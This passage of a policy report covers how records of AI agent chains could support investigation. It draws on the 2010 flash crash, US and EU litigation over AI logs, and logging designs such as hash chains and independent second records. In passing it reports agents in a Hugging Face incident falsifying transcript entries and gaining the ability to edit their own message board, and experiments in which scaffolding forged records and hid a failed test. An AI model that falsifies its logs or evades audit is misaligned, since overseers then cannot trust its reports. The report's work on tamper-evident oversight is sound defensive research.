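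### Competing accounts of the crash

The CAT shows the sequence of events in shares and options about as well as any system could. The E-Mini market is a test of how much knowing the sequence explains. CME had a complete record of its trades and orders in 2010, but researchers and officials have drawn three different accounts of that year's crash from it.

The joint report emphasises one large order. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When other traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

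The best evidence for this account is a comparison with a sale of similar size that the same fund had carried out within the previous year, using staff and several algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. But by the joint report's own figures, the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts when prices stopped falling, and it sold the rest while they recovered. CME, which had an interest in defending its market, argued that an order making up less than 9% of the volume could hardly have caused the crash.

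A second account centers on high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little overnight. The joint report found that they first bought from the fund, then sold about 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their holdings. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly trading with one another, which raised the volume that the fund's algorithm was following.

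Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using the CFTC's record of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted 15,422 accounts by how they had traded and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. These 16 did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which suggests that they did not start the crash. In a 2011 draft, the same researchers concluded that these traders had made the crash worse without triggering it. Both findings can be true, because selling holdings within seconds is harmless when other buyers are waiting but can speed up a fall when they have gone.

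The third account appeared in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in west London. His program had placed very large orders to sell E-Minis slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they would probably never trade. This practice, called spoofing, was meant to make other traders expect heavy selling. According to the CFTC's complaint, these orders at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the market on 6 May, and the program changed or replaced them over 19,000 times that day. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

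Sarao's plea settles what he did but not its effect. The CFTC alleged only that he had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. His program stopped at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall, and he had used it on many other days without a crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined every order in the E-Mini market, including those that never led to a trade. They found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash and judged the joint report's explanation consistent with the data.

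### Why the same records did not settle it

Part of the disagreement came from what people chose to look at. Kirilenko and colleagues studied completed trades, which show hardly any trace of spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them). The joint report does not mention spoofing. In 2015, the lawyer for an anonymous whistleblower said that the client, a trader, had found the pattern by going through data from the day of the crash. The charges came almost five years after the crash. In a similar case involving shares, the CAT's operator could have deleted the order records by then, unless investigators had saved a copy.

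But the dispute continued after researchers had studied all the orders. The three accounts agree on most of what happened but disagree about whether prices would still have crashed if the fund had set a minimum price, if the high-frequency traders had held on to their contracts for a minute longer, or if Sarao had stayed out of the market. More than one of these changes might have prevented the crash, in which case the accounts are compatible. The records cannot show which changes would have prevented it, because that depends on how thousands of other traders would have responded.

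Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which a large sell order in a nervous market produces a crash without any news, which shows that such an order could have been enough to cause the real one. But the simulated traders follow rules the researchers chose, and the real programs belonged to firms that have no reason to share them. Investigators of AI agents are in principle better placed, because they can replay an agent's decision, as UK AISI did. If a chain crosses several companies, though, they would need every company's cooperation. Without it, they would have to invent the missing agents' behaviour, as Aldrich and colleagues did for their traders.

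The trading records also left out reasons. They showed that buy orders in the E-Mini market had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level, but the joint report's explanation for the fall came from interviews. Firms said that their systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and that staff had then tried to work out whether the prices were real and how much risk they could take.

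### Orders and free text

Some of the CAT's methods would work well for agents. If the bank and the income-checking firm recorded the same number for each request, anyone with access to both logs could join them. The CAT's quick error checks may be even more useful. In Guda and colleagues' consumer-credit system, trying to match records every day would have exposed the missing case numbers early. Records can also be linked without putting everyone's name in one place, as the CAT does with coded customer numbers.

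However, the CAT depends on orders being simple. An order states the security, the price, the quantity, whether to buy or sell, how long it remains valid and a few other terms, and every firm understands these in the same way. Agents, by contrast, exchange free text. Two firms could hold matching records of the request "verify monthly income", with a perfect identifier and an exact timestamp, and still disagree about whether it meant gross or net income.

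Markets have free text and speech too, and the CAT mostly avoids them. Its rules exempt spoken quotes and announcements on exchange floors until July 2030. When the SEC considered that exemption, firms also complained that natural language from conversations away from the floor would be hard to process. In January 2026 the SEC exempted some electronic replies to requests for quotes as well, if the trader giving the quote must take another step before a trade can happen. It decided that their value to regulators did not justify the difficulty and cost of collecting them. Regulators still see any order that follows. In a chain of agents, exploratory messages like these may contain the misunderstanding an investigator is looking for.

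A split order is also easier to check for missing parts than a task passed between AI agents. The broker's 40 small orders must add up to 20,000 shares, so a missing one leaves a visible shortfall. No similar check reveals that the intake agent left out the applicant's covering note when it shortened the application to a one-line request.

At 2024's event volume, the CAT's 2026 budget comes to about $1 per million events, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent roughly $300 in computing credits per transcript, much of it on working out what the agents had meant.

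## Records in court and the right to an explanation

Only regulators may search the Consolidated Audit Trail, so an investor who loses money in a crash cannot use it to find out why. People harmed by a chain of agents also depend on records that belong to others, mostly the companies that ran the agents. In the US, they can sue and demand those records through the court. European courts order much less disclosure, but EU law gives people some rights to their own data and to an explanation of decisions about them.

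### How a US litigant gets records

E-discovery is the preservation, search and handover of electronic records in litigation. Under a definition quoted by the American Association for Justice, a company must keep relevant records once a lawsuit is "pending or reasonably foreseeable". It must also suspend any routine deletion that would destroy them. If the loan refusal had happened in the US, a letter from the applicant's lawyer would probably trigger this duty for the bank. But the income-checking firm might never hear of the refusal and could keep deleting transcripts on its usual schedule.

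The applicant must then sue, because parties can normally demand records only after a lawsuit begins. A court can dismiss the case early if the complaint does not state enough facts to make the claim plausible. This is a serious obstacle for someone who knows only that a bank refused them a loan because of "insufficient income".

If the case proceeds, each side must hand over the relevant records that the other requests and that are in its "possession, custody, or control". Control can extend to records that another company stores. Some courts require a legal right to obtain them, while others require only the practical ability to do so. If the bank's contract entitles it to the scoring firm's logs, the applicant can probably get them through the bank. Otherwise the applicant must subpoena the scoring firm or sue it too. Mondaq's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* lists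 prompts, outputs and metadata such as timestamps, model names and request IDs among the things a litigant may seek. Request IDs could help match one company's records to another's.

Requests must also be proportionate. The judge weighs what is at stake, how much each side can find out without help, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The income-checking firm could hand over one applicant's transcript with little effort. If the applicant wanted every case in which the agent had misread a payslip, the firm would have to review other people's financial data, and a judge might refuse the request.

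Federal Rule 37(e) applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records it should have preserved, and the lost records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. Allman (2024) explains that the court may presume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Before 2015, several appeals courts had allowed this presumption when the party was only negligent. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), the change does not apply to physical evidence, so in some courts a bank still risks a harsher penalty for carelessly shredding a paper file than for carelessly letting an electronic transcript expire.

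A separate legal duty to keep records does not close this gap. According to the official note to Rule 37(e), a company with such a duty does not necessarily owe it to the litigant.

All of this assumes that the records exist. A litigant can normally request only existing documents, and a company that never stored its agent's context has nothing to preserve. Courts have made rare exceptions. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, and the court ordered it to start keeping server logs it had chosen not to store. The judge reasoned that the data already existed briefly in the servers' memory. An agent's context also passes through memory, so a court could apply the same reasoning to a company that runs agents. Such an order would apply only to future runs, so it could not recover the context from the applicant's income check.

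### The OpenAI chat logs

In May 2025 a court issued a much larger preservation order in the copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers are pursuing against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users, and the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs from then on, including chats it would otherwise have deleted. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) reports that later proceedings ended this requirement. OpenAI said at the time that the order did not affect business customers whose agreements ruled out any retention. A company running agents under such an agreement would therefore have been outside even this unusually broad order.

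The parties next disputed how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI keeps tens of billions, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and the parties agreed on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and supply only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this offer and in November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

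OpenAI objected that producing the logs would violate its users' privacy. Wang answered that the company had not explained how, given the protective order limiting what the publishers may do with the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce them in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. Stein also gave users' privacy less weight because they had voluntarily disclosed the conversations to OpenAI. That argument fits agents less well, because the loan applicant gave a payslip to a bank and probably didn't know that another company's agent would read it.

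The refusal to let OpenAI filter the sample would matter in a case about agents. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's first search for relevant transcripts missed most of the agents involved. A victim who received only the defendant's search results would have little chance of noticing such an omission.

Relevance mattered more than the number of records in deciding what was proportionate. In the same litigation, OpenAI asked for material from the New York Times's internal AI tools, and the newspaper objected that it would have to review about 80,000 entries. Mondaq's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable* reports that Wang found this request irrelevant and disproportionate. The 20 million chats were direct evidence of what ChatGPT produced, while the newspaper's own use of AI had little to do with the claim.

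### Rulings close to agents

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ordered a company to produce an agent's transcript or tool-call log. The closest ruling on an agent is *Airbnb v. Tillman*, described in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026). Alan Tillman, who is defending a trademark case without a lawyer, let OpenAI's Codex agent work in a folder containing Airbnb's confidential documents. A protective order required him to certify certain safeguards before submitting such material to an AI tool, including that he could delete it from the tool afterwards. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. On 2 December the court ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the documents, and barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material.

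The case was about confidentiality, not what the agent had done. But Tillman said that he could erase his own copies but could not certify what the provider's retention and backup systems did. Similarly, a company that rents a model often cannot promise to produce records because it does not know whether the developer still has them.

The ruling could also make transcripts harder to use once a victim has them. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on AI analysts to read the transcripts. A litigant who obtained similar records under an order like Tillman's would have to certify that the AI tool used to read them could delete them, and might be unable to certify this.

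In another case, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, nobody had kept a full record of the prompts given to an AI model. An environmental group's expert witness had used GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents from those that the oil company Shell and its co-defendants had produced. The defendants asked for the prompts. The group said that it had not stored the experimental ones and had already supplied the search terms. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), a good-faith statement that nothing more exists ordinarily settles such a dispute, but a research assistant's earlier declaration had mentioned prompts. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts.

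A district judge affirmed the order in November. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he added that prompts used to choose what an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinion, which her side must disclose under the rules. The group has until 18 December to comply, but a court order cannot recover unsaved prompts. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* suggests that parties agree in advance what happens when an AI tool does not keep its history or cannot export it. If an expert used AI analysts to explain what a chain of agents had done, the court could also require the analysts' prompts.

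### Privilege

US law protects confidential communications with a lawyer (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared for litigation (work product). In February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither protection applied to about 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner had used Claude to outline his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, and because Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to pass data to third parties. He held that the documents were not work product because Heppner had made them without his lawyers' direction.

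Other courts have been more protective. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court held that a plaintiff without a lawyer had not lost work-product protection by using AI, since AI platforms are "tools, not persons". Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) places *Morgan v. V2X* on the same side. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls Rakoff's ruling flawed and warns that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide.

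These protections would not normally cover the transcript of an agent doing a company's everyday work. The income-checking agent was not seeking legal advice or preparing for a lawsuit. But the firm's lawyers might later tell another agent to read that transcript and work out what went wrong. Rakoff suggested that an AI tool used at a lawyer's direction might arguably count legally as the lawyer's agent. If so, the applicant could obtain the raw transcript but not the second agent's analysis of it.

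The protection has limits. In 2020 a Virginia court made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A company that routinely investigates its agents' errors could face the same argument.

### Proving that a log is genuine

Before a jury can see a log, the party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they claim it is. The threshold is low. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a witness can describe the system that made the record and show that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies, typically by matching the digital fingerprints (hashes) of the copy and the original. Hash-chained logs would make both certificates easier to give.

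An authentic record may still be wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, notes that the other side can argue that certified output is unreliable. OpenAI could truthfully certify that a transcript came from its system even if an agent had falsified entries in it, as happened in some of the Hugging Face transcripts.

The rules of evidence have a gap when a party presents an AI's conclusions without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no rule squarely prevents. As first proposed, Rule 707 would have subjected such output to the same reliability tests as an expert's opinion. After mixed public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May 2026 not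 to advance the rule and rewrote it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above the drafters sent it back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible date more than three years away. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the drafters scheduled an October symposium on whether they need the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward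 mothballing" the project.

Even if adopted, Rule 707 would cover only some uses of agents' records. An applicant could offer a transcript to show that the agent reported €2,400 without triggering the rule, because this would prove what the agent did without relying on its judgement. The rule would apply if the applicant offered an AI analyst's conclusion that the agent had confused net with gross pay.

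### Product liability in the EU

Most courts in the EU have no equivalent of American discovery. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 creates a limited version for people harmed by defective products, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that has no such disclosure rules.

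Someone who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A company might therefore have to join its agents' logs into a readable sequence, which an American court would not normally require. The company wouldn't have to supply records of events it never recorded.

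The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The preamble's example of such a breach is a product that lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires, so the absence of a log required by the AI Act could itself help a claimant. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, causation or both, the court must presume whichever the claimant shows to be likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

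Suppose a person's filing agent passes a clean-up job to another company's agent, which deletes the family's only copies of their tax records. The directive covers the loss of data not used for work, so the family could sue both companies for the cost of restoring the files. If both agents were defective, either company could be liable for the whole amount, so the family would not need to work out each one's share. But if the second agent was not high-risk and its maker stored nothing, the maker would have no evidence to withhold and would not have broken any logging law. The family would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases and first show that a defect was likely.

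Logs may also be deleted before a claimant sues. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, while the AI Act lets companies delete logs after as little as six months. If a company deleted evidence before the claim, the directive does not clearly treat this as a failure to disclose it. National rules on destroying evidence may help, but they differ between countries.

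The refused loan falls outside the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss and discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have covered such claims. Under that proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk systems, and would have presumed a breach of the duty of care if a company disobeyed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

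### Explanations of automated decisions

The loan applicant would do better under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, if a fully automated decision significantly affects them, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the scoring firm cannot avoid the duty by saying that the lender made the final choice.

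*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

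The court also said it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such an answer comes close to explaining what caused the result, which none of the logging duties covers. The scoring firm could tell the applicant that an income of €4,200 would have raised the score from 41 to 52, still below the bank's threshold of 55. To give that answer months later, the firm would need the old version of its model.

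Article 86 of the AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation. It covers most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and applies when a deployer's decision based on the system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 depends on the same postponed definition of a high-risk system as Article 73, so it is equally unclear whether it applies yet.

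Article 86 fits the loan chain poorly. If each firm assesses its own agent, the scoring firm deploys the scoring agent, but the bank makes the decision. The bank would have to explain only its own decision agent, and could say that the score was 41 and the threshold 55. If the chain counts as one system with the bank as its deployer, the explanation should also cover the income check and the score. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in data protection law by treating the score as a decision, but it might not read Article 86 the same way.

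Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask a lender to have a person explain an automated credit assessment and review the result. This may be the loan applicant's most useful right, because a human reviewer at the bank could compare the €2,400 with the €4,200 on the application.

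### The loan applicant in both systems

In the US, if the income-checking firm counts as a consumer reporting agency, the applicant might sue it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. In the EU, the applicant would start by requesting data and explanations. The records that explain the error are held furthest from the bank, and they may also be the first to be lost.

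| Company | What the applicant could do in the US | What the applicant could do in the EU | When the records may be gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Sue, or subpoena the application, the income reply and the score | Request the data, an explanation and a human review | After 25 months in the US; often after several years in the EU |
| Scoring firm | Subpoena the factors behind the 41 | Request an explanation, including the effect of a different income | Logs after six months, once the AI Act's duty applies; the old model possibly sooner |
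| Income-checking firm | Sue, or subpoena the transcript | Request the data and its source | Whenever the firm chooses, if its agent is not high-risk |
| Developer of the income-checking firm's model | Subpoena any stored prompts and raw reasoning | Probably request the data through the firm that rents the model | After 30 days under Anthropic's 2025 default terms, or at once if the firm had agreed on no retention |

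If the applicant complains after three months, the model developer has probably deleted its copy. An American applicant must then file a suit and get through early objections before sending subpoenas. A letter asking an outside company to preserve its records generally does not bind that company unless it expects to be sued itself. The income-checking firm might therefore lawfully delete the transcript while the applicant is still arguing with the bank.

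The European applicant can start without a lawsuit but may not know which companies to ask. The bank must name the recipients of the applicant's data if asked. It has a month to answer, or three if the request is complex, and the next company then has the same time. If both take three months, an applicant who complained three months after the refusal gets the last answer nine months after the refusal. If the income-checking firm works only on the bank's instructions, the request for its data must go through the bank.

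Companies do not have to keep data just in case somebody asks for it, and the GDPR's preamble says they should not. However, people can ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. A European applicant who sent this request to every firm at once would have a better chance of saving the transcript than an American who wrote only to the bank, though neither could save a transcript that the income-checking firm had never kept.

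### Presumptions in place of missing records

If records are missing, a court can still decide the case by presuming facts against the party that should have had the records. This moves the risk of missing evidence from the victim to the company that could have kept it, and costs far less than having analysts read thousands of transcripts. It also gives companies a reason to keep records before anyone complains. A bank that expected to lose cases because its suppliers' transcripts were missing would demand transcripts in its contracts.

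The existing presumptions are too narrow to have this effect on most chains. The American one requires intent, so it doesn't apply to a firm that routinely deletes records after a short period and has no reason to expect a lawsuit. The European one applies to withheld evidence, and a firm that records nothing has little to withhold. Under either presumption, a company that kept a full transcript can be worse off than one that kept none, because the transcript may prove the error. The directive's presumption about missing logging equipment avoids this problem, but only where a law already specifies what the product must record.

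A wider presumption would sometimes count against the wrong company. The bank may have kept everything it received, while the income-checking firm deleted the transcript that would have cleared the bank. Making the bank pay could still be fair to the applicant, who did not choose the supplier, if the bank could then recover the money from the firm. But the bank would need evidence of the firm's error to do that, so the missing transcript would be a problem again in the second lawsuit. The presumption might also lead companies to store far more personal data than they need.

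If a court presumed that the income-checking agent had made a mistake, it would still have to decide whether the mistake caused the refusal, which is why the Product Liability Directive treats defect and causation as separate questions. A court could presume both and order compensation, which may be all the applicant wants.

But nobody would know which company had to fix what, and the agent might go on reporting the wrong income for other applicants.

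## Agent records that regulators could require

An investigator can find out which company has to fix the income check only if each firm made records while its agents were working. Regulators could ask for much better records than current laws clearly require, because most of what firms would need to produce them already exists in commercial toolkits, draft standards or research prototypes. It is harder to decide how much firms should keep, for how long, and who may read it.

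### Six elements of a useful record

| Element | What it helps establish | State of practice |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier, passed on at every handover | Linkage and sequence | A web standard exists, but agents do not always pass the identifier on |
| The person who authorised the task, and the limits they set | Authority | Permission servers can record this; a draft standard for agents omits important details |
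| Exact versions of the model, prompt and scaffolding | Cause, because replay depends on them | The main logging format has fields for some of these but does not always require them |
| A copy or fingerprint of the context | Context | Optional in the main logging format |
| Tool calls with their results | Sequence and context | Several toolkits record the calls already |
| Storage outside the agent's reach | Integrity | Prototypes exist, but common frameworks lack it |

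The shared identifier is the easiest element to add. Trace Context, a standard for web services, defines a short field that carries the same identifier from one service to the next. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a proposal for tracking what chains of agents cost, notes that agents have to pass this identifier on when they hand over work through protocols such as A2A. The agents in the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes do not yet do this. Each of the five agents writes its own log, and engineers have to join the logs to follow a single request.

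A shared identifier would connect the three firms' records in the loan chain, but a firm could still change its own entry later. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a stronger link for work that crosses company boundaries. The receiving agent's record would name the requesting agent, state the limits of the authority that the requester passed on, and include a fingerprint of the requester's log entry. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. If the bank later reworded "verify monthly income" in its log, the entry would no longer match the fingerprint held by the income-checking firm.

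Investigators often can't tell from ordinary logs who authorised an action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that different assignments of authority can leave identical logs. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address, and the agent's log shows that a user confirmed this in the chat window. But the server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and document. The click proves only that somebody's account registered a confirmation, whereas the firm's policy required an approval on the server.

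The record should therefore include the details of what the person approved. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for agents' audit records. Zhao finds that these fields cover the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. In the loan case, recording "authorised to report gross monthly income" rather than just "authorised to check incomes" would have let anyone see that the agent had reported the wrong figure.

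Replay depends on knowing the exact versions of the agent, its model and its system prompt. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose log formats many companies use. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the model the software requested and the model that responded. The last two can differ because a developer may request a model by a general name that covers successive versions. But the conventions require the agent's version only when it is available, and only recommend recording the model that responded. A regulator could make both fields compulsory and also require the version of the system prompt.

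The same conventions make the system prompt and the messages sent to the model optional, so a firm that follows them may keep almost none of the agent's context. Storing only fingerprints of this material would reveal less than storing the full text. If the bank still had the payslip, an investigator could compute its fingerprint and compare it with the stored one to confirm that the income-checking agent had received the same file. But the firm would have to store the full text of the summaries that agents write of their own earlier work, because nobody else has a copy.

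Records of tool calls are the easiest to obtain. According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service supplies a trace of the agent's steps with each response, and OpenAI's toolkit traces tool calls, handoffs and safety checks by default. Bindschaedler and colleagues would also record the model's proposed action separately from the action the software carried out, along with any policy check or human approval in between. Such a record would include the blocked first email missing from the log in Nian and colleagues' example.

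### Three entries in a hash chain

A hash chain reveals later changes to a log. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping digital documents. Suppose the income-checking agent's log has three entries. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
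| 1 | Received request: "verify monthly income" | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Read payslip: €4,200 gross, €2,400 net | 7c1e | 93af |
| 3 | Reported monthly income: €2,400 | 93af | b05d |

The software computes each entry's fingerprint from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If an employee later deletes "€4,200 gross" from entry 2, that entry's fingerprint changes to, say, 41d8. Entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 93af, so anyone who checks the chain will notice the mismatch.

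The employee could hide the change by recomputing entry 3 as well. Entry 3's fingerprint would then no longer be b05d, but only someone who had kept the original fingerprint could tell. An edit to the last entry can go unnoticed even if the forger recomputes nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and a simple hash chain revealed every edit except the one to the final entry.

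The firm can therefore give an outsider the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one fingerprint per batch of 100 events on a public blockchain, which they estimate would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. They acknowledge that a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler for companies that can agree on one in advance. In a regulated industry, the regulator could hold the fingerprints, which would make a blockchain unnecessary.

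A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the log. The firm signs b05d with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But the firm can also sign a rewritten log, so the signature does not replace the outsider's copy.

Neither method shows that the log is complete or true. If the agent first found €4,200 and the software never recorded it, the three entries would still form a valid chain. If the software wrote "payslip lists only €2,400" at the time, the chain would preserve that false statement.

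### A second record of the same events

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this by making an agent's scaffolding falsify its records during the run. The scaffolding left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

Software that isn't designed to hide anything can also leave gaps in the record. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the scaffolding rejects the reply, asks for another and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model were missing calls the model had made.

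Careful reading often misses such problems. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then showed altered and unaltered records to AI readers and people. One of the best AI readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

A second record worked far better. Dai and colleagues routed all traffic between the scaffolding and the model through a separate program, which kept its own log. They also recorded the processes the agent started and the files it changed. By comparing the separate log with the scaffolding's record in both directions, they found 64 of 66 alterations in records they had not seen before. In the 84 unaltered records, the comparison flagged no invented text. It flagged missing text in 15, all of which SWE-agent had really omitted.

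The agents in these tests worked for at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that nobody can bypass or alter the second log. That log also has to cover actions, not just messages. In another experiment, the scaffolding told the model that a failed software test had passed. The message log contained the same falsehood, but the process log exposed it in all 11 runs where the software test had failed. *ExecWeave* (2026) likewise argues that a trace written by an application does not independently establish that an action took effect.

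None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a second record, but other companies in a chain of agents often have one. The bank has a copy of the request and the €2,400 reply, and the developer of a rented model may have the prompts. When Dai and colleagues retrieved one developer's stored copies of 708 model calls, every copy matched their log exactly. An investigator could therefore check the income-checking firm's transcript against the developer's copy, if they asked for it before the developer deleted it.

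Zhao suggests that every organisation name a second record-keeper for each kind of consequential action, such as a mail server for emails, and regularly compare the two records. A regulator could require this without prescribing any technology. It could also require that agents cannot edit or delete their own logs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that prevents such changes by keeping the log on a different machine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gained the ability to edit their own message board.

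### The fields of Agentic Process Evidence

Agentic Process Evidence, Kainan and Hershman's format for software development, combines many of these elements. Each session's log must identify the session and the scaffolding, including its version, and list events with their times. The log may also record the model the firm requested and the model that answered.

The signed statement about the whole process must identify the outcome, the software involved, the accountable person, the start and end times, and how the process ended. It may also list the session logs, the tools, the human reviewers, and any policies or guidelines the agents received. For the loan, the accountable person would be a bank employee.

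The format makes too much of this optional for an investigator. In one of Kainan and Hershman's examples, a customer-service agent denies a refund. The statement about such a case may omit the session log if the log contains another company's product secrets. A reader would then know which policy the agent received and that it denied the refund, but could not check how it applied the policy. The income-checking firm would probably claim the same exemption. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software that could store these records. They have not shown how many of the optional fields firms would fill in.

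### Standards and identities for agents

The standards that a regulator might cite are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the project's website, says its AI conventions now have a separate repository. In November 2026, *The Two-Ledger Model* still listed their status as "Development". *AUDITA* (2026) mentions another IETF draft, which specifies hash-chained records for agents and maps them to Article 12 of the AI Act. But that draft assumes a single writer and does not trace how one agent's instructions led to another's actions. The EU's own logging standards are also unfinished, so a law would stay useful longer if it listed the facts a record must contain and left the format open.

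Official work on agents has concentrated on identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre is examining how to identify agents, verify their identities and control what they may do. Zhao notes that NIST's draft guidance on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves complete systems to future work, so it has no field for the approval steps around an agent.

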